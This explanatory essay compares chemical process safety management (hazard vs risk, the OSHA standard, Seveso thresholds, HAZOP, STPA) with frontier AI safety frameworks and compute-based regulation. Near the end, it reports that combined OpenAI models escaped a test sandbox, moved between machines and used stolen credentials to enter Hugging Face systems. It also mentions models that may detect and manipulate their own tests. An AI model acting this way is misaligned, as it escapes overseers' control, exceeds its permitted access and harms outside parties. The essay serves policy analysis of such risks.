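# Chemical process safety management and the governance of dangerous AI capabilities

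## What process safety is, and what it would mean to apply it to AI

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes such as oil refining, ammonia production and the bulk storage of chlorine. Process safety management is the set of practices a company uses to do this, including identifying what could go wrong in a plant, adding safeguards, reviewing proposed modifications and investigating failures. Engineers and regulators developed most of these practices between the 1970s and the 1990s, after several accidents that each killed dozens of people and one that killed thousands. Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable AI models have been writing policies for models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Researchers have begun to ask how much these companies could borrow from older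 industries.

Process safety starts by distinguishing hazard from risk, which people often confuse in everyday speech. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, such as a tank of liquefied chlorine. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The tank is the same hazard in a desert or beside a school, with new valves or corroded ones, but the risk is much higher in some of these conditions than in others. Safeguards lower the risk but don't remove the hazard. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an engineer has accounted for every safeguard, and it never reaches zero while the chlorine is there.

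Process safety also differs from preventing everyday injuries such as falls, cuts and burns, which happen often enough for a company to count them every month and see whether they are becoming rarer. A given plant may never have a large explosion, so going ten years without one is very weak evidence about how close it has come. BP's managers took declining injury rates as a sign that the company's US refineries were safe, until an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005.

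The central event in process safety is loss of containment, an unplanned release of material from the equipment meant to hold it. Nearly every major chemical accident involves one. A vessel may overfill or a pipe may thin before the release, and afterwards a spark may ignite the material or gas may drift towards houses. Engineers can add safeguards at both stages, such as a high-level alarm before the release and a gas detector or an evacuation plan after it.

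Governments wrote process safety rules in response to major accidents. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and two years later a runaway reaction at a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, spread dioxin over neighbouring towns where hardly anyone had known of the danger. The European Community responded in 1982 with the first Seveso Directive, which required operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to identify their major hazards and notify the authorities. People living nearby had to be told what to do in an accident. European legislators replaced the directive in 1996 and again in 2012. In the United States, Congress acted after the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India and a 1989 explosion at a Phillips petrochemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 23 people. It ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal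 workplace regulator, to write a standard as part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The agency issued it in February 1992 as 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

The standard lists its 14 elements one after another, but they are easier to follow when grouped by function.

| Job | Elements | What the employer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know the process | Process safety information; employee participation; trade secrets | Write down the properties of the chemicals, the technology and the equipment; consult workers; give the people doing safety work the information they need even where it is confidential |
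| Find hazards | Process hazard analysis | Have a team study what could go wrong, and revisit the study at least every five years |
| Control them | Operating procedures; training; contractors; mechanical integrity; hot work permits; emergency planning and response | Set out safe operation in writing, train staff and check contractors, inspect and test equipment, permit welding near the process only under conditions, prepare for a release |
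| Manage change | Management of change; pre-startup safety review | Review a modification for new hazards before making it, and check new or modified plant before starting it |
| Learn | Incident investigation | Investigate catastrophic releases, and events that could reasonably have become one |
| Audit | Compliance audits | Check at least every three years that all of this is happening |

Much of the standard sets duties and lets the employer choose the method. For the hazard analysis, a company may use a HAZOP (a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks how each part of a process could deviate from its design intent), a fault tree, a checklist or something equivalent. The elements also depend on one another. A team cannot analyse a reactor if nobody has recorded the sizes of its relief valves, and its analysis becomes inaccurate as soon as someone reroutes a pipe without telling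 the team.

### Dangerous capabilities and safety frameworks

In AI, the closest thing to a physical object is a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or change it through further training. A dangerous capability is an ability of the model that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model can acquire such a capability along with general skill at biology or programming, even if the developer didn't intend it, and the developer tests the model to find out how strong the capability is.

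A developer can keep a model's weights on servers it controls and let users send requests to the model. It can then filter requests, keep logs, suspend accounts and withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. The developer then cannot see what people do with the model or switch it off, and a user with some skill can train away its refusals.

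A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions. The developer works out how a model could lead to catastrophe, sets the level of dangerous capability at which it commits to stronger safeguards, and tests its models against that threshold. The safeguards include security to prevent theft of the model's weights and limits on what users can get from the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys the twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. METR is a research organisation that proposed the idea in 2023. All twelve companies had some limits on deployment and eleven had security measures for weights, but only nine had capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which they would halt development. Seven committed to testing that tries to draw out everything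 a model can do, which matters because a developer could miss that a model has crossed a threshold if its tests underestimate the model.

The three best-known frameworks have all changed since their first versions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. It reaches "Critical" when it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In May 2026 the company published a separate governance framework covering legal requirements in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the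 foundation. The company used the Preparedness Framework that August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The new version adds Tracked Capability Levels below the framework's main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that a tracked level triggers assessment and proportionate mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. This resembles an alarm set below the trip point in a chemical plant. The revision also raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

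Anthropic has moved furthest from its original position. Its first policy, from September 2023, set "AI Safety Levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. The company no longer binds itself to the second list. It cites a collective action problem, in which one careful developer stops while careless ones go on, so the careless ones set the pace and the world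 may end up less safe. A chemical company could hardly argue this way about its own tank, because a rival's bad valves in another country do not change the danger to the people downwind of it. The argument is stronger for AI, where the harm from any one developer's model can reach everyone. It also supports rules that bind all developers at once, and Anthropic itself concludes that third-party oversight of all of them is probably the best route.

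Anthropic has since applied the research threshold, which it counts as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. Later that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). At least one developer therefore now treats a threshold as met on the basis of a forecast, which is more cautious than waiting for a test result.

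### Translating the terms

Inventory, the amount of hazardous material on a site, corresponds to capability. Containment corresponds to control of the weights and of access to the model. A release corresponds to a user misusing the model through the ordinary service, a thief taking the weights, or the model itself taking harmful action that nobody asked for. In each case the developer has lost control of a dangerous capability, which is the AI equivalent of loss of containment.

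Process safety translates less directly to AI when it depends on measuring the hazard. A plant operator can weigh a chemical inventory, but AI capability has no unit. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what the model can do than to a measurement of it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have.

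Control of the weights most closely resembles containment in a chemical plant. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website its 2024 plans to give staff only temporary access to weights, with the minimum necessary permissions and a colleague's prior approval. Control of access to a hosted model fits the comparison less well. A chemical plant can sell its product while keeping its chlorine inside, but a hosted model's harmful answers leave by the same route as its useful ones. Containing them means distinguishing between requests, as a pharmacist does. An open-weight model has no containment, because the developer has deliberately released the weights for anyone to copy.

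Deliberate misuse is a harder problem. Process safety was developed to prevent accidents, and its estimates rest on failures such as worn pumps and misread gauges, which don't adapt to get around safeguards. Someone who wants to misuse a model studies its safeguards, tries again after a refusal, and may tell others what worked. A filter that catches 99 in 100 ordinary harmful requests may catch hardly any from a person who has learned which kinds get through. Chemical regulation deals with much of this problem separately from process safety. The United States set up a programme against theft and sabotage at chemical sites in 2007, but Congress let it lapse in 2023.

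Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws a similar line for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, whereas loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can examine the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back. Loss of control is an accident in the sense that no human intended the harm. But Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns models with some capacity for "subterfuge", and the company gives no guarantee about a technology that may learn to detect and manipulate its own tests, which a corroding pipe cannot do. Engineers may therefore need to treat a capable enough model with the suspicion they normally reserve for intruders, even when guarding against accidents.

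### The gap between AI practice and established risk management

Two studies led from Oxford have compared what AI developers do with what older industries expect. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards, chiefly ISO 31000 on general risk management and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. It also draws on safety standards, including one for medical devices. The frameworks were ahead in some respects. They included simple early tests that trigger deeper ones, channels for reporting incidents, and provision for outsiders to test a model, all of which the general standards rarely cover.

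The five frameworks fell short of the standards on basic points. Most left their definition of risk implicit, and they mostly began from a fixed list of risks, where the standards describe a procedure for finding them. The developers seldom explained why they set a threshold where they did. They also did not show how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of a harm, so a reader could not tell whether the same tier in biology and in automated research meant the same level of risk. In civil aviation, by contrast, regulators limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

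The 2026 review goes through risk management stage by stage and also argues, more forcefully, that developers use capability as a stand-in for risk. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much risk can differ between developers whose models cross the same capability threshold. Suppose two developers offer the same model, one to 100 million members of the public and the other to 10,000 vetted researchers. Suppose also that each year one user in ten million makes a serious attempt at a weapon, and that safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100. The first developer should expect ten attempts a year, with one getting past the safeguards every ten years. At the same rates, the second should expect one to get past them every 100,000 years.

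Ziosi and colleagues also found that many AI safeguards are too new to have a track record, so nobody can state their reliability as confidently as an engineer can state that of a well-understood valve. Developers often leave out a safety margin, the allowance for tests that miss something or safeguards that people get round, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. They also tend to judge each risk separately and say little about how to add the risks up. Some developers measure only marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, every release can look harmless while the total risk rises.

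These findings deserve somewhat less weight because the two studies share a lead author and several others, so they are hardly independent, and both judged framework versions from 2025. The newer documents address part of the criticism by using terms the Oxford group wanted. Anthropic's policy now requires Risk Reports that assess the overall level of risk from its models by considering capabilities, threat models and safeguards together. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a step for inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has one for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The measurements behind these terms are still limited, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. The 2026 review also excludes security, including the theft of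 weights, so it does not assess that part of containment.

Many process safety practices need no numbers, so missing numbers don't rule out the whole discipline for AI. Whether a practice carries over depends on what it assumes about the hazard and whether AI meets that assumption. For example, under the mechanical integrity element, an inspector who gauges the wall of a pipe assumes that steel usually thins slowly, that the gauge will show the thinning, and that a pipe sound in March will probably be sound in June. None of these assumptions holds reliably for a filter on a model's requests, which can work for months and then fail in an afternoon when somebody finds a way around it and posts the method. Testing AI safeguards on a schedule still makes sense, but the tests must be far more frequent than pipe inspections, and the tester must be someone who is trying to break in.

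## Deciding which sites and which models the rules cover

Chemical regulators list the substances their rules cover, because a rule that applied to "dangerous plants" would let every operator argue that its own plant was safe. The process safety standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) names about 130 toxic and reactive chemicals and gives each a threshold quantity, the amount at which the standard begins to apply. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* sets the threshold at 1,500 pounds for chlorine and 250 pounds for methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. Flammable gases and the more easily ignited liquids have a threshold of 10,000 pounds.

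These quantities are rough. Phosgene and sarin have the same threshold, 100 pounds, although sarin, a nerve agent, is many times more lethal. The Environmental Protection Agency runs a parallel rule to protect people outside the site, and its threshold for methyl isocyanate is 10,000 pounds, forty times OSHA's. The thresholds let an employer use the weight on a delivery note to check whether a rule applies, but they don't mark the point at which the gas becomes dangerous.

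The European Seveso directive has two tiers. A site that reaches the lower-tier quantity of hazardous substances must notify the authorities and adopt an accident prevention policy. A site that reaches the upper tier must also write a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. The directive counts all the hazardous substances on the site, whereas the American standard counts those in one process, meaning vessels that are connected or close enough to be involved in the same release.

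| Substance | US standard, per process | Seveso lower tier, per site | Seveso upper tier, per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chlorine | 1,500 lb (0.68 tonnes) | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Phosgene | 100 lb (0.045 tonnes) | 0.3 tonnes | 0.75 tonnes |
| Methyl isocyanate | 250 lb (0.11 tonnes) | 0.15 tonnes | 0.15 tonnes |

An operator could try to stay outside such a list by keeping a little less than the threshold of several substances. The Seveso directive prevents this with a summation rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance, q, by its threshold, Q, and adds the results. The directive applies if

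q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1.

A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia is below the lower-tier threshold for each, but the directive covers it because 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which is more than 1. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the site stays in the lower tier. Operators calculate separate sums for toxic hazards, fire and explosion hazards, and environmental hazards. The American standard does not add up its listed toxic chemicals this way, so an employer with 1,400 pounds of chlorine and 240 pounds of methyl isocyanate in one process can stay outside it.

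### Hazards that no list contains

The summation rule adds up amounts without accounting for reactions between the chemicals. Chlorine and ammonia can react to form nitrogen trichloride, an explosive, when there is excess chlorine. The sum would still be 1.1 if they didn't react.

For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the US Chemical Safety Board collected records of 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled reactions in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, which killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the Environmental Protection Agency's process safety rules covered. OSHA had chosen which reactive chemicals to cover largely by a fire-protection rating of how unstable each substance is by itself, and about 60 per cent of the incidents involved chemicals with no rating or the lowest one. In 1995, five workers died at Napp Technologies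 in Lodi, New Jersey, after water got into a blender containing sodium hydrosulfite and aluminium powder, neither of which is on OSHA's list.

The share of the Board's recorded incidents that involved unlisted chemicals does not measure how much more dangerous those chemicals are. The records were incomplete, and if the standard works, it should prevent some incidents with listed chemicals and so raise the unlisted share. But 167 incidents are enough to show that the gap in coverage was real. The Board also found that, for more than 90 per cent of them, published literature already described the hazard, so companies could have looked it up.

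The Board recommended that OSHA extend the standard to hazards arising from combinations of chemicals and from process conditions. Two decades later OSHA had not done so. In 2003 New Jersey extended its own rules to reactive mixtures, identified by the heat they give off, which a laboratory can measure. Under the Seveso directive, operators must instead count both the dangerous substances already in the tanks and those that a process could foreseeably generate if it went out of control.

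### Counting the computing used in training

AI laws mostly begin with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a common type of language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words) in the training data. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

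Both laws count computing beyond the first training run. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's law, SB 53, counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, in which a model gets rewards for good results) or other material modification. Neither law counts the computing a model uses to answer users, although extra time to reason can make a model more capable.

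The count of training operations has become a poorer guide to capability than legislators expected. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, and backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that Kaplan's figure includes all of it. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside the law's definition of a "frontier model".

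The law probably still covers Anthropic. Under the definitions that the California Department of Technology reproduces, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the line, and "most" allows for some Anthropic models above it. But duties that attach to each frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report, would not apply to the models below the line. A rival that matched those models without ever training one above the line would not be covered at all. Europe's line is ten times lower and would cover many of these models, though Kaplan's figure does not show how many.

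### Revenue and tested capability

California adds a revenue threshold to its compute threshold. While the bill was before the legislature, a committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators later raised it to $500 million. A developer that reaches only the compute threshold publishes a high-level report, while one that also reaches the revenue threshold must publish a full safety framework, according to another Assembly analysis. These tiers resemble Seveso's, but California separates them by revenue, whereas Seveso separates them by how much of the hazard is present.

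Revenue indicates who can afford to comply and is easy to find in audited accounts. But a regulator can learn nothing about a model from it, and a small company with a very capable model may have the fewest people working on safety. Chemical law has also made exceptions by type of business. In 2013 an explosion of ammonium nitrate at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas killed 15 people. OSHA's process safety standard did not list ammonium nitrate. It did list ammonia, but it exempted the company's stock because the company was a retailer. A Michigan bill would use spending instead of revenue, covering any entity that spent $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

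A capability trigger is the one most directly tied to the hazard. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, evaluators would ask novices to carry out simulated steps towards a biological weapon, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. With such a test, the rules can cover a small but dangerous model that a compute count would miss and exempt a large one that can do little harm.

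Testing costs far more than counting operations, however, and a developer can't do it until the model exists. It also covers only the capabilities that someone thought to specify. If a law applied only to models that had shown a dangerous capability, a company could avoid it by testing badly. New Jersey's heat measurement is less vulnerable to this because another laboratory can repeat it on the same mixture and should get much the same result.

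### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure in November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.69 means about 50 per cent.

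Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Such a limit would be more like a hold point in construction than a threshold quantity, because developers would stop there until they met the milestone.

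One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects better training methods, which lower the loss without raising the number of operations. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures for its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. A regulator that tracked only compute could miss such a change.

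Kaplan's main objection is that the measure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and so leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, barely differ on OpenAI's graph. A limit on loss alone would hardly have distinguished models that reason at length before they answer from earlier models.

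Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing how they arrange training or format the test. His third is that a cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models break text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. The model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90 per token, while the one that divides it into 130 scores 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves.

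Anthropic has an interest here, since a careless per-token comparison would make its models look closest to the limit. Its first objection is still sound, because OpenAI's own models show the same effect. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, and Kaplan also wants several, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies disagree mainly about how much to rely on a single number.

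### Models that become dangerous in combination

A model below every threshold can become dangerous when someone gives it tools, trains it further or sets it to work with other models. This is the closest AI equivalent of the reactive chemicals gap, and counting compute does little to close it. For example, if a user fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations using another 10²² (both figures are invented), the total rises by only 0.025 per cent, yet that may be enough to train away the model's refusals.

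Giving a model tools or combining it with other models need not add to the compute counted toward a threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and then used stolen credentials. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED attributes the lack of a duty to report to the law's definition of an incident, and the 's models were not small ones that fell below a compute threshold. But the danger came from the combination of models, tools, network and missing filters, and a threshold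 for one model covers only part of that.

The person who makes the combination may also be outside the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, while an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered providers of computing power. By contrast, a chemical company that buys two harmless powders and blends them operates the plant where they react, so rules for plant operators can cover it.

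One remedy would be to follow Seveso's rule about foreseeable products and require developers to assess a model with the tools, fine-tuning and companion models that its users can reasonably be expected to give it. The EU's AI Act already does part of this. The Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and the criteria it must consider include the tools the model has access to. But someone has to foresee the combinations. Chemists could have found most of the reactive hazards the Board examined in the literature, but there is no comparable reference for how a new model will behave with a new tool. Developers would have to test, and they could try only a small fraction of the combinations that millions of users will come up with.

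### The case for crude triggers

Compute thresholds remain defensible despite these objections because they only have to determine who must do a risk assessment. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the tests that California must consider when it revises its definitions. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the question should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute does fairly well on all three. Developers must plan it in advance to reserve the chips, and using the chips leaves a record in invoices and electricity bills. A company also has much less room to dispute a count of operations than to dispute whether its model gives novices real help with a weapon.

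When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that rules for only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, still included a compute threshold. His warning applies most strongly where people assume that any model below the threshold is safe. It applies less where the threshold is low, developers above it can show that their models are harmless, and regulators can also cover exceptional models below it, as in the EU's scheme. A low threshold makes some developers pay for assessments of harmless models, but that is usually a smaller loss than missing a dangerous one.

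Even a low compute threshold needs updating more often than a chemical one. A pound of chlorine is as toxic as it was in 1992, but the same amount of computing can train a more capable model each year. If the computing needed for a given capability fell to a third every year (an invented rate), matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ in just over two years. backslashN argues more broadly that treaties relying on monitoring large computing clusters would have less time before unmonitored ones became dangerous. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions every year, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027. A separate state review in November proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's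 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would make the compute threshold matter less for the most basic duties.

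## Hazard and operability studies

Once the rules cover a plant, its operator has to work out what could go wrong there. Chemical companies mostly do this with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The method grew out of work at Imperial Chemical Industries, then a major British manufacturer, where in 1963 three people met three days a week for four months to go through the plans for a new phenol plant. They first asked what alternatives there were to each part of the design, but later switched to asking how each part could deviate from what its designers intended, as HAZOP teams still do.

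A hazard and operability study takes a lot of time. A medium-sized plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, needs around 40 meetings. The benefit is that the team asks the same questions about an ordinary drain line as about the reactor, so the study doesn't depend on somebody guessing correctly where the danger lies.

### How a team carries out a HAZOP

One official account of the method, the NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), comes from the Australian state of New South Wales. The department suggests a team of about five to eight people, including engineers who designed the plant and staff who will run it. The chair should know the method well and be independent of the operator. Where a HAZOP is a condition of planning consent, the department usually has to approve the chair by name. The work then goes in this order:

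1. The team divides the plant into nodes. A node is a section small enough to have one clear purpose, typically a pipe with the vessel at each end of it.
2. The designer explains what the node is for and the conditions it should run under. This is the design intent.
3. The chair combines a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guide word. The standard set is "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Each combination that makes sense, such as "more flow", is a deviation.
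4. The team asks what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it. It drops deviations that have no credible cause or only trivial effects.
5. For the rest, the team lists the existing safeguards and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, the secretary records an action and the name of the person responsible for it.
6. When the guide words run out, the chair marks the pipe as finished on the drawing and picks the next one. After the last pipe, the team reviews the drawing as a whole.

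The team's job in the meeting is to find problems. The department advises against trying to solve difficult ones then, because that would stall the study.

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the current text of the US federal standard in the eCFR, requires employers to write down certain facts before the team meets. These include the safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions, and what would happen if someone mixed the wrong materials. Without the limits, the team would have nothing to measure the guide word "more" against. At least one team member must know the particular process and one must know the method. Afterwards the employer must resolve every recommendation, document how, and keep the record for as long as the process exists.

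The invented example below is a small plant that makes bleach by bubbling chlorine gas from a drum into a tank of caustic soda solution. The node's intent is to feed 50 kilograms of chlorine an hour and to stop while some caustic soda is left, because the tank begins to give off chlorine once all the caustic soda has reacted.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
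| No flow | Drum runs empty | Batch stops | Operator sees the flow reading | None |
| More flow | Flow meter reads low, so the controller opens the valve too far | Caustic soda runs out early and chlorine leaves by the vent | High-flow alarm on the same meter | Fit a chlorine detector at the vent that closes a separate valve |
| Less flow | Dirt partly blocks the line | Batch takes longer | Operator sees the flow reading | Clean the filter monthly |
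| Reverse flow | After the valve shuts, chlorine left in the line dissolves and draws liquid back | Wet chlorine corrodes the line, and liquid may reach the drum | Non-return valve | Add a device that lets gas in to break the suction |
| Tank holds something other than caustic soda | Driver connects an acid tanker to the wrong pipe | Acid reacts with leftover bleach and releases a cloud of chlorine | Label on the pipe | Fit couplings that an acid hose can't join |

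The "more flow" row shows why the team lists causes before it counts safeguards. The plant has an alarm for high flow, but the alarm takes its reading from the meter that has gone wrong. New South Wales has its teams ask, for each deviation, whether the operator will know that it is happening, and in this case the operator wouldn't. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the standard term for this, a hidden failure. A flat spare tyre is an example, because the driver doesn't notice it until it is needed.

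The quality of a HAZOP depends on the drawings, the team and the chair's discipline in keeping the team to the procedure. Even with good drawings, a HAZOP can miss hazards in the design intent, because the team looks for deviations from that intent. If the intent is wrong, a plant can operate exactly as intended and still catch fire.

### STPA and the missed valve

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to address that limit. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that many accidents now happen while every component works as designed, as the protective devices did before the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Software is the clearest case. It doesn't wear out like a pump, but it can contribute to an accident by doing what its programmers wrote in a situation they hadn't considered. Leveson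 therefore treats safety as a problem of keeping control of a system, and broken parts as only one way to lose control.

An STPA has four steps. First, the analysts agree with the people affected which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. "Hazard" is defined more narrowly here than elsewhere in process safety, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the bleach plant, a loss would be a poisoned worker, and the hazard would be chlorine flowing into a tank with no caustic soda left.

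Second, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller commands and what information it gets back. Controllers can be programs, operators, managers or regulators. Each one acts on a process model, which is its picture of the state of whatever it controls and can be out of date.

In the third step, the analysts look for four ways each command could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Suppose the command is to close the chlorine valve. Chlorine escapes if the controller never gives the command, or gives it ten minutes after the caustic soda has run out. Closing the valve on time can still draw liquid back up the line. If the valve stays shut too briefly, chlorine flows again before anyone has refilled the tank.

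The fourth step is to work out why a controller would do any of these things. Perhaps it closes the valve after a fixed time, which was right until the company began buying weaker caustic soda. Nothing has broken, and chlorine still flows at 50 kilograms an hour. A good HAZOP team might also catch this by asking about "less" caustic soda. An STPA team is more likely to, because it has to ask what information the controller has.

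The best evidence on which method finds more comes from a fertiliser plant, in a comparison that Jamal and colleagues published in 2022 and that Leveson describes as the most scientific so far. The system was a unit for removing carbon dioxide, with both automatic and human controls. Before it went into operation, a qualified team under leaders with decades of experience carried out a HAZOP, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributor was that the valve supplying seal gas, which keeps process gas from leaking out of machinery, needed to shut off when the methanator (a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane) shut down automatically. None of the 436 actions the HAZOP team produced dealt with this.

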